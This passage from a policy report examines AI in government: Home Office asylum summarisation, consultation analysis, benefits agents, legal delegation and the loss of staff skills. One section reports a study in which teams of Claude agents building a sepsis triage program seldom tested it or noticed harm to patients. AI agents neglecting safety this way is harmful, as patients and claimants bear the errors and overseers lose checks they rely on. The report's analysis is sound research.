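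Several of these conclusions are conditional, and the opinion is advice to a campaign group that wants the Home Office to suspend the tools. A court might disagree. The Home Office has since answered one criticism, at least on paper. The lawyers had found no clear guidance telling officials to consider all the source material, but a month later Norris told Parliament that officials were required to do so. It is harder for a policy statement to answer the criticisms that links are missing and that claimants cannot correct the summary.

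John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, has said little about the tools. His inspectors examined the quality of asylum decisions as a whole, and gathered their evidence between June and December 2025, before the summarisation tool was in general use. His report, published in June 2026, describes AI in asylum casework as "in its infancy" and the policy search tool's performance as varied. None of his three recommendations deals with AI. Open Rights Group has called on the Home Office to request an inspection of the tools themselves.

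Tuckett's staff survey gives an independent view of the policy search tool, which accounted for most of the AI use the survey recorded. Of the 138 decision-makers who gave an opinion on whether their AI tools were accurate and relevant, 72 agreed and 21 disagreed. Fewer saw a benefit to their productivity, with 55 saying there was one and 38 saying there was not. Inspectors also found that officials had inappropriately used Copilot and ChatGPT, which are general commercial chatbots, in interviews and decision letters. This supports the Home Office in one respect, because some officials under pressure will use a chatbot whether or not their employer provides one, and an official tool at least gives the department a single system that it can test.

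### Consultations, where nobody knows the right answer

Specialists can check an asylum summary by comparing it with a transcript and counting the errors. A summary of a public consultation is harder to check. A government may receive thousands of comments on a proposal, and although each has a definite wording, there is no single correct summary of them all.

Suppose a council proposes to close a bus route and gets 1,000 replies, 900 of which use the same text from a campaign website. Twelve people write that the bus is their only way to reach a dialysis clinic. One analyst might list the clinic as a separate theme, while another might file those replies under "access to services", along with complaints about shops. Both readings are accurate, but a councillor who sees only the second summary may never hear about the clinic.

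The UK government has built a tool called Consult for this work. Its language model reads the replies and proposes a list of themes, officials edit the list, and the model then assigns each reply to one or more themes. Its first live use was on a Scottish Government consultation in 2025 about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials evaluate the tool by comparing its labels with those of human analysts, and the government reported a close match in the Scottish case.

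A close match means the tool is unlikely to be much worse than the people who did the job before, but it cannot show that either got the public's views right. Agreement is easiest to reach on common themes, which make up most of the labels. If a tool labelled the 900 campaign replies correctly and misfiled all twelve about the clinic, it would still agree with a careful analyst on 98.7% of the 912 replies. To find out how the tool handles rare but important points, an evaluator has to test for them separately, for example by having analysts pick out unusual replies in advance and then checking how the tool labelled them.

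The case for using these tools is still better here than in asylum work. The governance scholar Beth Simone Noveck writes in *Democracy's Compression Problem*, published by Reboot Democracy, that governments already collect far more comments, complaints and reports than they can process. AI can sort in hours what once took a team days or weeks. Without this imperfect machine reading, many people's submissions would probably go unused.

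### Briefs for ministers

A ministerial brief is a summary meant to select the facts that matter. If the minister has ten minutes before a meeting, somebody must choose four facts out of forty. Two good officials would choose differently, and a minister who works with them for a while learns, for example, that one worries about cost and the other about the courts. The minister can also ask either of them why they left a point out.

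A language model could produce a good first draft of such a brief, and could help a minister question an official's version by listing what it left out. But an official who adopts the model's draft without reading the file cannot explain why the other 36 facts are missing. If several departments use the same model, their briefs may also leave out the same things. A cabinet that used to hear several partial views of a problem could then mistake the repetition of a single partial view for agreement between departments.

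Losses also build up when a brief summarises documents that are themselves summaries. If each stage keeps 90% of the important facts, three stages keep about 73%, and the final reader cannot tell which facts are missing.

### Standards for a summary

Noveck proposes several standards for AI summaries of public input, and three of them would work for most government files. The first is fidelity to what people said. Officials usually test this by checking each sentence of a summary against the source, which catches invented claims but not omissions. To measure omissions, a specialist has to read the transcript and list its important facts before seeing the summary, then count how many the summary contains.

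The Home Office could spare the time for this. Reading 203 transcripts at 72 minutes each would take about 244 hours, which is the time the tool is supposed to save on roughly 640 cases. Testing a random sample this way would show how often the tool leaves out facts that matter, which none of the published figures measure.

Noveck also wants summaries to preserve disagreement. "Most respondents opposed the closure" is a poor summary if bus drivers and passengers opposed it for incompatible reasons. A summary of an asylum interview would likewise include both an inconsistency and the claimant's explanation for it, and leave the official to judge whether the explanation holds.

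Her third requirement is that readers can trace each statement in the summary to the underlying evidence. Links to the evidence make inventions quick to find and slant easier to judge, but they don't reveal omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. A designer could address this by also marking the passages of the transcript that the summary doesn't refer to. An official could then read those passages first, which would take less time than reading the whole transcript but would rely on the software to mark them correctly.

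Defenders of AI summaries can fairly reply that officials never read everything before. The record of asylum decisions supports them. Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* reports that in 2024 only 52% of decisions met the Home Office's own standards, and that the National Audit Office found "significant or fail errors" in 42% of decisions sampled in the year to May 2025. Tuckett's inspectors read case files and found that some officials had failed to explore important facts or had recorded them badly. All of this happened before the summarisation tool was in general use. A tired official may well skip page 37, and might learn about the brother only from a good summary.

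Officials skip different things when they read, so their mistakes vary from file to file. A model that tends to omit a certain kind of information, such as medical details, may omit it from thousands of summaries. A repeated fault is easier to find and correct if somebody tests for it.

Whether the tool improves decisions also depends on what officials do with the time they save. If they spent the 23 minutes reading the difficult parts of the transcript more carefully, it could do so even with some gaps in its summaries. But 84% of the decision-makers in Tuckett's survey thought senior managers put quantity first, and 2% thought they put quality first. In July 2025 managers raised the productivity targets when none of the main decision-making units was meeting its quality target.

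## Action: AI agents that carry out government business

The Home Office defends its asylum tools by pointing out that a person still makes the decision. An AI agent weakens that defence because it can change the record, stop the payment or send the letter itself. A caseworker who reads a bad summary at least has a chance to doubt it before anything happens to the claimant.

### One claim through the chain

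Suppose a cleaner's hours fall from 30 a week to 16, and she asks the benefits office to raise her housing benefit. Her employer changed its name in March, so the tax database lists her wages under two companies. The office's agent handles the request in six steps.

| What the agent does | Authority it relies on | What happens to the error | Who might answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads her message and payslips | Her own request | No error yet | Whoever chose which documents the agent accepts |
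| Plans the work | The office's procedures | The plan omits a call to the employer | The team that wrote the agent's instructions |
| Queries the tax database | A data-sharing agreement | One job looks like two | The tax agency for the data, the office for the misreading |
| Changes her income and award | The statute that lets the office set awards | The misreading takes legal effect | The official who holds that power |
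| Sends the decision | The same statute | Her payment falls | The official named on the letter |
| Reports back | The office's procedures | The report describes her income as "checked against tax records" | The manager who relies on the report |

Her benefit goes down when it should have gone up. The misreading would have done no harm if the agent had stopped after the third step. The final report makes the misreading harder to find, because the agent did check the tax records.

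A caseworker could have made the same mistake, but she would have had the payslips in front of her, and the tribunal could later have asked her why she had not telephoned the employer. With the agent, everyone in the right-hand column has a decent excuse, because the tax data was accurate, the instructions were sensible, and the official named on the letter never saw the claim.

### How small errors add up

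If each step in a twenty-step chain works 99% of the time and the steps fail independently, the whole chain succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). An office that ran 10,000 claims through such a chain would make at least one error in about 1,800 of them. At 95% reliability per step, only about 36% of claims would have no errors.

Real errors are rarely independent. A confusing file may cause the agent to make mistakes at several steps, which concentrates the errors in fewer claims. The share of claims without errors could range from 80%, if no two errors fell in the same claim, to 99%, if every error fell in the same 1% of claims. So 82% is near the pessimistic end. Many errors are also harmless, such as a misspelt street name.

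Checks can raise the share of claims that end correctly. Suppose the first 17 steps only prepare the decision, while the last three change the record, the payment and the letter. If someone checks each claim after step 17, and catches and corrects 90% of the faulty ones, the share rises from 82% to about 95.5%. Most of the remaining failures come from the last three steps. If the office can also hold those steps for a week and undo 90% of the mistakes in them, the share rises to about 98%.

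90% is a high estimate, though, given how rarely Home Office caseworkers reported bad asylum summaries. A second copy of the same model could check the work cheaply, but it may well misread the two company names in the same way.

### What governments have switched on

Among publicly known cases, Ukraine has gone furthest in using AI agents for government business. In September 2025 it launched Diia.AI on Diia, the state's online services portal. The assistant issues income certificates to people who ask for them in ordinary language. It reached the mobile app in May 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). In the app, it issues residency certificates for adults and children and notifies people of traffic fines, with a link to pay. The ministry calls this version an open beta, and it runs on Google's Gemini model.

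Each of these tasks has a single right answer, because a certificate repeats what a register already contains. Early use was also mostly conversation. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reports that by March 2026 more than 200,000 people had tried the assistant and it had issued just over 6,000 certificates. The ministry has since reported 3 million users of the app's agent in its first month, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*.

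Estonia's Bürokratt does less than its reputation suggests. In 2025 the plan was to work on personalised agents from 2026, according to GovInsider's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt*. But in June 2026 the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), which runs Bürokratt, still described it as an assistant that helps people find information and, when it can't, passes them to a member of staff (RIA, *Artificial Intelligence*). Autonomous assistants are the subject of a separate research project.

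*We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) describes Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform as "building" conversational access to procedures that cross several agencies. The United Arab Emirates has also set a target of moving half of its federal sectors, services and operations to agents within two years. A count of working services would be better evidence of adoption than this target.

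The British government has a chatbot and is planning a separate AI agent. The government blog post *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, is designed to answer questions only from official guidance. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic won the right to build a pilot of the agent, as Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK*. The pilot is due to start with job seekers, and Anthropic promises that the agent will actively guide people through government processes.

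America.gov, the most visible of the US projects, is also the least autonomous. The Trump administration launched the chatbot in September 2026, and it mainly answers questions and links to other federal sites. Passport applications are due to begin moving onto it in December, but the State Department will still decide them, according to FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026). Google is offering governments a preview of an agent product that the health department already uses, according to the company's account in Will (2026), *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’*.

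The State Department has $17.3 million for agents that will work on its help desk and assist with research. Will's *New TMF investments* (2026) reports a promise that a person will review every automated decision, along with a forecast that the agents will save more than 100,000 staff hours a year. Both may come true, but time spent on review will reduce the hours saved.

The US tax service's pilot comes closest to the benefits claim above. Machine-learning models already flag suspicious tax returns. In *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026), an official told FedScoop that the planned agent would read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, "build a case" and hand it to an employee, who decides. He gave no date for deployment. The employee would keep the legal power to decide, but only after a model had flagged the taxpayer, and the agent's summary would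 determine which parts of the reply she reads first.

None of these governments says its agent settles disputed claims on its own. This offers limited reassurance, because Robodebt raised debts automatically with much simpler software.

### The case for agents

Supporters of AI agents emphasise the benefit to citizens. A widow may have to report her husband's death to the pension office, the tax office, the land registry and the council, each with its own form. If agents handled the whole process, she would report it once. Manuel Kilian, who runs a government technology centre in Berlin, told the World Economic Forum (2026) that agents let governments move "from automating individual tasks to delivering entire outcomes".

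Roman Kyslyi, the Ukrainian ministry's chief AI officer, argues in a column for RBC-Ukraine, *Епоха AI-агентів*, that people who cannot manage forms lose money they are entitled to, and that they are often the people who need it most. The column is about a new voice function for Diia.AI, which he expects to matter most to older people and people with poor sight. The ministry also plans for Diia to offer people benefits before they ask, using data about them already in state registers. It wants the first such service running by the end of 2026, according to InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026).

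Offering benefits is a good place to begin, because the errors are mild. A person who receives an offer by mistake loses a few minutes, provided somebody checks eligibility before paying. Missing an eligible person is worse. If a register fails to list someone as a student, she gets no offer and has no reason to suspect she missed one.

There is still little evidence for these benefits. Kyslyi's column supports the claim that agents save governments time with examples such as Britain's Consult and the US inventory of AI uses, neither of which is evidence about agents.

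A stronger argument is that citizens will use their own agents to deal with government. Parazzoli and Monge distinguish these from agents that a government deploys. A government cannot choose the model a citizen uses, see the instructions she gave it, or tell whether she meant what the agent submitted in her name. Citizens' agents can also file applications and appeals much faster than people can, so Parazzoli and Monge expect scarce staff time to go to whoever has the most effective agent. A free public agent would at least help people who cannot afford a good private one.

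For now, most of this is hard to do in practice. Parazzoli and Monge cite a World Bank-led benchmark of 166 countries, which found that in every country AI systems were better at describing public services than at using them.

### Can software exercise an official's power?

In September 2026, a group of government officials working under the OECD published *Governing with agentic AI*, a post that gives their own views. They describe a change from tools that answer questions to systems that a person gives "the goal and the boundaries" without directing each step. The officials agree that agents could bring real value, but that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. They come from different legal traditions and do not expect agents to develop in the same way everywhere.

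Those traditions matter because a statute usually gives a power to a particular person, such as a minister or a tax commissioner. Under an old common-law rule, a person who holds a delegated power may not pass it on unless the statute allows it. Ministers cannot make every decision themselves, so in 1943 the English Court of Appeal held in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* that officials may act in a minister's name. The court relied partly on the minister's duty to answer to Parliament, and on the expectation that a minister would give important work to suitably senior officials.

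A minister can answer to Parliament for software too. The rest of the reasoning is harder to apply to an agent, because an agent has no seniority and nobody can question it later, under oath, about what it took into account. A lawyer might argue that the official decides and the agent is only a tool, like a calculator, but this holds only when the official has actually reached a conclusion.

In the Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a system that generated a letter, which he did not read before it went out. The letter appeared to let Pintarich clear his tax debt with a lump sum, and he paid it. The tax office then demanded further interest. Two of the three judges held that the office had not decided to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of making that decision, so Pintarich was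 still liable for it. The third judge dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to reflect how agencies now work.

Legislatures can settle part of the problem in advance. Australia's social security law lets the head of the department use computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the head's own. German administrative law has allowed fully automated decisions since 2017, but only where another law permits them and an official would have had no discretion or room for judgement.

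The Australian rule settles who made the decision, but a court must still decide whether the decision was lawful. Robodebt's averaging would have been unlawful whoever carried it out. The German rule suits certificates and fixed tariffs, but it excludes much of the work where a language model would be most useful, such as weighing a claimant's explanation for a late form.

A statute like Australia's may also hide a difference between a coded rule and an agent. An official can read a coded rule before approving it and know roughly what it will do to each claim. But when she approves an agent, nobody has settled beforehand how it will treat the cleaner's two employers, so it is a stretch to call the result her decision, even if it legally counts as hers.

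Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, wants AI agents to have digital identities so that it is clear "who is acting on whose behalf with what rights", as Government of Estonia's *Prime Minister Michal* quotes him. The plan covers agents that act for a person or a company. Such an identity would help to establish which agent changed a record and who had authorised it. A person or an agency would still have to be accountable, because an agent cannot resign, pay a fine or face a committee.

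### Several agents and no one in charge

An office may well split the cleaner's claim between agents, with one reading documents, one querying databases and one writing letters. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how dividing work this way affects safety. The study used software and consulting tasks outside government, and every agent was a version of Anthropic's Claude.

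In the main task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were asked to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Reaching 95% required catching at least 27 cases, which put the average cost at $1,445 or more, even with no false alarms. The researchers compared the compromises chosen by a single agent and by a team of a manager and eight coders, running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

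With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. An agency could not have predicted either result from the other or from testing a single agent.

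Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others in the group. They had a model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients or tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the researchers accounted for these behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points. This is a correlation, since nobody assigned the behaviours at random. On the news task, the explanation held consistently for only one model.

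Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, and neither did giving them a group chat. In the best arrangement, one agent served as safety lead and could change any file, and the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole team. This team scored 32 points higher than the ordinary team on the sepsis task.

A benefits office would find this awkward to copy, because a cautious office would not want an agent that can change anything. It could instead let the lead test and halt the whole chain, but not alter an award. The study did not test that version. A weaker, related measure, which required agents to report safety concerns to the manager, did not close the gap on the sepsis task.

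### Limits that hold when the agent is wrong

An office can write "never reduce an award by more than £50" in an agent's instructions, but the limit then depends on the agent following them. If the benefits database rejects larger reductions, the limit holds whatever the agent concludes. Permissions can also restrict an agent to what its task requires. An agent that reads payslips does not need permission to change an award, and one that drafts letters does not need permission to send them. Estonia's plan includes limits of this sort, such as letting an agent only view data, or prepare a payment up to a set amount, according to Fintech Baltic. A two-year Estonian project with a budget of €1 million is testing permission checks and where a person's approval or signature should be required (RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*).

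Caps on volume limit how far a mistake can spread. If an agent may reduce at most 40 awards a day and the office takes three days to notice a fault, no more than 120 people lose money. A cap at twice the old rate of reviews would have stopped Robodebt's letters on the first day. The managers wanted the higher volume and would presumably have raised the cap, but somebody would have had to sign off on the increase. A cap on spending limits overpayments in the same way.

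Delays are most useful before steps that the office cannot undo, and whether a step can be undone should be judged by its effect on the person. A clerk can restore a deleted award in a minute, but that will not get the cleaner her flat back if she has been evicted in the meantime. The office could let the agent raise awards at once but hold reductions for two weeks, while the claimant sees the proposed change and the reason for it. Whenever the agent was right to propose a reduction, the office would overpay for two more weeks.

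Finally, a named official should answer for the agent. If she has to approve 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, she has about 14 seconds for each, and her approval means little more than pressing the button did for Dutch grant officials. Staffing may not allow even that. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that a US agriculture official had used that word to describe the practice. It is more realistic to make her responsible for the agent's permissions, caps and delays, and to give her the power to switch it off. These settings are few enough for one person to know them all and explain to a tribunal why she chose them.

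## How unused skills disappear from public bodies

An official can set sensible caps and delays for an AI agent only if she knows what an ordinary claim looks like. She probably learned that by deciding claims herself, but her successor may never have decided one. Vladimír Šucha, who used to run the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, asked an audience in Florence which human abilities are disappearing unnoticed and whether anyone measures the loss (*Preserving Human Agency in the Age of AI*, 2026). Three months later, he explained in an essay for Social Europe how he thinks this loss happens in public institutions.

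### From saved minutes to lost judgement

Šucha's argument begins with a tool that works. Suppose a language model drafts the benefits office's decision letters and saves each caseworker half an hour a day. The finance department notices that fewer people could produce the same number of letters. Junior posts are cut first, because juniors write the routine letters that the model writes best.

Juniors learn which explanations hold up by drafting routine letters, and seniors pass on what they know by correcting the drafts. Without juniors, both stop. The letters still go out on time, so the figures that managers watch don't get worse. Over the years, the seniors retire or fall out of practice. Eventually the office can reach decisions only through the AI system, and too few people remain who would notice that a well-written letter is wrong.

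Students at the London School of Economics similarly argue in *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities* that the tasks AI automates most easily are often the ones through which professionals build their judgement.

Šucha thinks institutions are more at risk of losing unused skills than individuals are. A person who relies too heavily on a tool may notice and stop. A public body saves money in this year's budget, but whoever runs it later has to deal with the consequences. The manager who automates a team meets a target, and no one has a target for whether the office could still work without the system in five years. He also doesn't expect the European Union's AI Act to catch the problem, because it assesses systems one at a time. He compares this to testing each source of pollution separately and never measuring the total.

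The argument needs evidence both that people lose skills, or never acquire them, when a tool does the work, and that public employers respond to savings by cutting junior posts.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A good manual could hardly replace an office's experts, because much of what they know is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called "tacit knowledge", which people have but cannot fully put into words. Most of us can pick out a friend in a crowd, for example, but could not describe the friend's face well enough for a stranger to find them.

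In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found something similar when he studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. Written instructions alone were never enough, and every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Collins later described collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a community and its relationships. In the benefits office, this might include knowing whom to ask about a farmer's income and whose doubts to take seriously.

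Some managers hope that AI will preserve this knowledge. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) reports that officials saw it as a way to keep an organisation's knowledge when staff turnover is high. The hope is reasonable for anything recorded in the files, such as the reason for a rule change in 2019. A model trained on thousands of past decisions may even pick up patterns that no official ever stated, so Polanyi's point is a weaker objection to machine learning than to a manual. But the staff still wouldn't have the knowledge themselves, and they would need it to notice when the model was wrong.

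### The ironies of automation

The idea that automation weakens the people who supervise it is more than forty years old. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over normal running and a human operator stood by for trouble. She pointed out that designers automated what they could and left the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks.

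Operators then had to watch the machine and take over if it failed. Taking over requires practice, and an experienced operator who has only watched for years may have lost the skill. Operators also tend to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal when they have less. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades in a similar way, because people recall what they use often and understand a process properly only by acting on it and seeing the result.

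The early years of automation can be misleading. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She also thought the most successful systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

The comparison between a plant and an office is imperfect. A plant operator may have seconds to act, whereas a caseworker can take an afternoon to look up a rule. But a failing plant usually sets off an alarm, while a wrong benefits decision may go unnoticed unless the claimant appeals.

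### How long the loss can stay hidden

A simple model makes the delay visible. Its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose an office's skill starts at 100, loses 10% a year, and recovers through practice. If people still do a share *p* of the work themselves, then:

next year's skill = 0.9 × this year's skill + 10 × *p*

When people do all the work, *p* is 1 and practice replaces the loss, so skill stays at 100. When they hand 80% of the work to a system, *p* falls to 0.2, and skill after *t* years is 20 + 80 × 0.9ᵗ. Measured output stays at 100 as long as the system works.

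| Years after the tool arrives | Skill with half the work handed over | Skill with 80% handed over | Measured output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 92 | 100 |
| 3 | 86 | 78 | 100 |
| 5 | 80 | 67 | 100 |
| 10 | 67 | 48 | 100 |
| 20 | 56 | 30 | 100 |

A manager who reviews the tool after a year would see full output and barely any loss of skill. Recovery is just as slow. If the office took all the work back after ten years, five years of full practice would raise skill only from 48 to about 69.

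The 10% annual loss is a guess. At 3% a year, skill would still be at 89 after five years. The long-run level doesn't depend on the rate of loss, because skill moves towards the share of work that people keep, which is 20% here. The most debatable assumption is that every case teaches the same amount. If the 20% that people keep are the hard cases, and each teaches as much as three ordinary ones, skill settles at 60.

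### What the British trial measured

Šucha's example of a real gain comes from the British government. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 officials in 12 organisations received licences for Microsoft's AI assistant from October to December 2024. The assistant drafts documents, summarises meetings and searches files. Officials reported that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year.

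The trial relied on users' own estimates of the time they saved instead of timing their work. Near the end, 7,115 users answered a survey and chose a range for their daily saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts took the midpoint of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. Enthusiasts were probably more likely to answer, since only 2% of respondents had never used the assistant, while about 20% of licence holders did not use it in a typical month. The true average for all 20,000 licence holders may well be lower.

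The trial supports the claim that officials find the tool useful, since 82% would not want to go back to working without it. It provides little evidence about skill, because Government Digital Service did not test what people could do unaided and could not establish how they spent the time they saved. Some users worried about depending on AI for tasks that need critical thinking, and 63% thought their productivity would fall without it. Even a proper test of unaided skill would probably have found no decline after three months, because skill in the model above would have fallen only to about 98 by then.

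### Doctors, engineers and accountants

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, which use a camera to search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 specialists who had each performed at least 2,000 of these examinations. Their clinics had introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but it was available only on some days. In the three months before the tool was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the tool.

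That is a fall of about a fifth, but the study had no comparison group, and the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. For such reasons, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats results like these as a signal to investigate further. Three months is also a very short time for such deep expertise to fade. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without the tool. If so, the doctors' attention had lapsed, which is easier to fix than a lost skill.

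A Norwegian trial found no such fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they had access to a similar tool. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
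|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and found that neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. But 13 doctors are too few to rule out a loss. For the experienced group, a fall from 28% to roughly 23% is within the margin of error, and that would be close to the size of the Polish fall. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

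Beginners who use AI may not acquire the skill at all, but the evidence is mixed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found that training with an AI tool improved their later colonoscopies. Software engineers learned less with AI in an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, described in Scientific American. The 52 engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The assisted group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about finding errors.

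One plausible explanation is that the tools give different kinds of help. The colonoscopy tool points at a spot and leaves the doctor to examine it, so she sees many more examples of what she is trying to find, whereas the coding assistant can do the task for the engineer. A risk score in a benefits office is more like the colonoscopy tool, and a model that drafts the whole decision is more like the coding assistant. The studies are small, so this is only a hypothesis. In larger randomised trials, with 1,222 people and tasks that included mathematical reasoning, Dumbalska, Bakker and Dubey (2026) found that AI assistance made participants less persistent and worsened their performance when they worked without it.

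The closest parallel to government is a northern European accounting firm whose staff were interviewed for *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023). The firm had used software for seven years to work out how clients' equipment and buildings lose value for tax purposes. The rules are complicated, and there is little official guidance on them. When the firm dropped the software to simplify its IT systems, experienced accountants found that they had forgotten how to do the work and had to relearn it slowly on the job.

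Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle. The accountants relied on the software and grew complacent because it worked. They paid less attention to what it did, stopped keeping up with the tax rules, and checked the results only roughly. Each of these habits eroded their skill and made them rely on the software more. While the software was running, both staff and managers could miss the loss. The software used no machine learning, and the evidence comes from people's recollections in interviews, but the pattern is very close to the one Šucha fears.

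### What is known about officials

There is much less direct evidence from government. Mikalef and colleagues drew on 31 interviews in eight public administrations, including the city of Copenhagen and the Italian social security institute. Some officials said they relied on AI more and more, and one data scientist had become "very dependent on it". Others feared losing touch with how their work is done. The researchers chose people with experience of AI projects, who probably use AI more than their colleagues, and did not test anyone's skill.

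A direct test of Šucha's argument would measure, over several years, what officials can do unaided, and compare the number of trainee posts in offices that adopted AI early and late. Neither the British trial nor the European interviews provide this evidence, and Šucha's essay gives no figures on junior hiring. For government, then, his account of lost skill relies on analogies with doctors, engineers and accountants, and his account of staff cuts on how managers usually respond to savings.

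The staffing step has at least one historical precedent. At the Dutch student grants office, form processors replaced the officials who made decisions, though only after about twenty years and a new law. Public bodies also lose experience without AI. Before the Home Office introduced its summarisation tool, it was losing 42% of its asylum decision-makers each year.

### When a lost skill is worth the price

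Some skills are not worth maintaining, because people could spend the time learning useful ones. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of handwriting after the keyboard and changing gears after the automatic gearbox. They think losing a skill becomes a problem when workers remain accountable for a task they no longer understand. A caseworker who has to defend an award before a tribunal doesn't need to be able to calculate it by hand, but she does need to know which income counts and why.

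Another objection is that officials can spend the time they save on harder cases. Over 70% of users in the British trial agreed that the assistant left them more time for strategic work or cut the time they spent on searching and routine tasks. If hard cases teach more than easy ones, as in the variant of the model that settles at 60, much of the loss disappears. Switching to harder cases works best for people who are already competent, because a trainee usually learns what an ordinary claim looks like before she can recognise a strange one. Bainbridge also warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

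Staff cuts are also a political choice. On paper, saving 20,000 people 26 minutes a day each equals the work of about 1,170 full-time officials. But the saving is spread across all 20,000, so no single job becomes unnecessary. A minister could abolish 1,170 posts, shorten the queues, or give seniors more time to train juniors. Šucha is probably right that budgets favour abolishing posts, but a government can keep its trainee posts if it wants to.

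The hardest objection for Šucha is that the AI system may make better decisions than the staff. Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims a year and gets 15% wrong without AI but 5% wrong with it. The system prevents 1,000 wrong decisions a year, which is a lot to give up to keep staff in practice. Now suppose a faulty update makes half the decisions wrong. If nobody notices for three months, the fault causes about 1,125 extra errors, more than the system prevents in a year. If someone notices within two weeks, it causes about 170. On these invented figures, the office should use the system but give up some of the gain to keep staff skilled enough to notice faults quickly.

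### Testing people without the tool

Šucha wants institutions to treat their staff's capacity as capital that AI draws down and managers must replenish. He does not want them to use less AI. One of his two remedies is a "dependency index", for which an institution regularly tests what its people can do without the system and tracks the gap between their assisted and unassisted performance.

The benefits office could run such a test on closed claims for which an experienced panel has agreed on the right decision. If 40 caseworkers each decided ten claims without the tool, the 400 results would measure the office's accuracy to within about five percentage points. At an hour a claim, an annual test would take 400 hours. It would reveal a large decline over five years, though probably not a small one in a single year.

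The gap between assisted and unaided scores can grow without anyone losing skill. Suppose caseworkers score 70% unaided and 80% with the tool, and three years later they score 70% and 92%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 22 because the tool improved. The office should therefore publish both scores and worry mainly when the unaided one falls. An office with a low unaided score would be in a weak position to refuse its supplier's terms. Di Santi and Florida (2026) similarly distinguish systems that improve joint performance without weakening the person from systems to which people gradually hand over their reasoning. They propose four measures to tell these apart, including a dependency ratio and a rate of "cognitive drift".

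Šucha's other remedy is to set a deliberate boundary between tasks that AI may take over and judgement that it must not quietly replace. In scientific advice to governments, he would let AI screen sources, sort them by priority and make forecasts that people can check daily against events. But he would not let it draft the policy options in a minister's brief, because the wording shapes what the minister considers possible and no later event shows whether that wording was right.

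The principle behind this boundary is to delegate work where mistakes soon come to light. Ranking benefits claims by risk is less safe to delegate than it looks, because fraud in unopened claims stays hidden. A team that is short of staff can also easily move the boundary a little at a time. If reserved tasks were listed in writing and only a named senior official could change the list, someone would at least have to defend each change.

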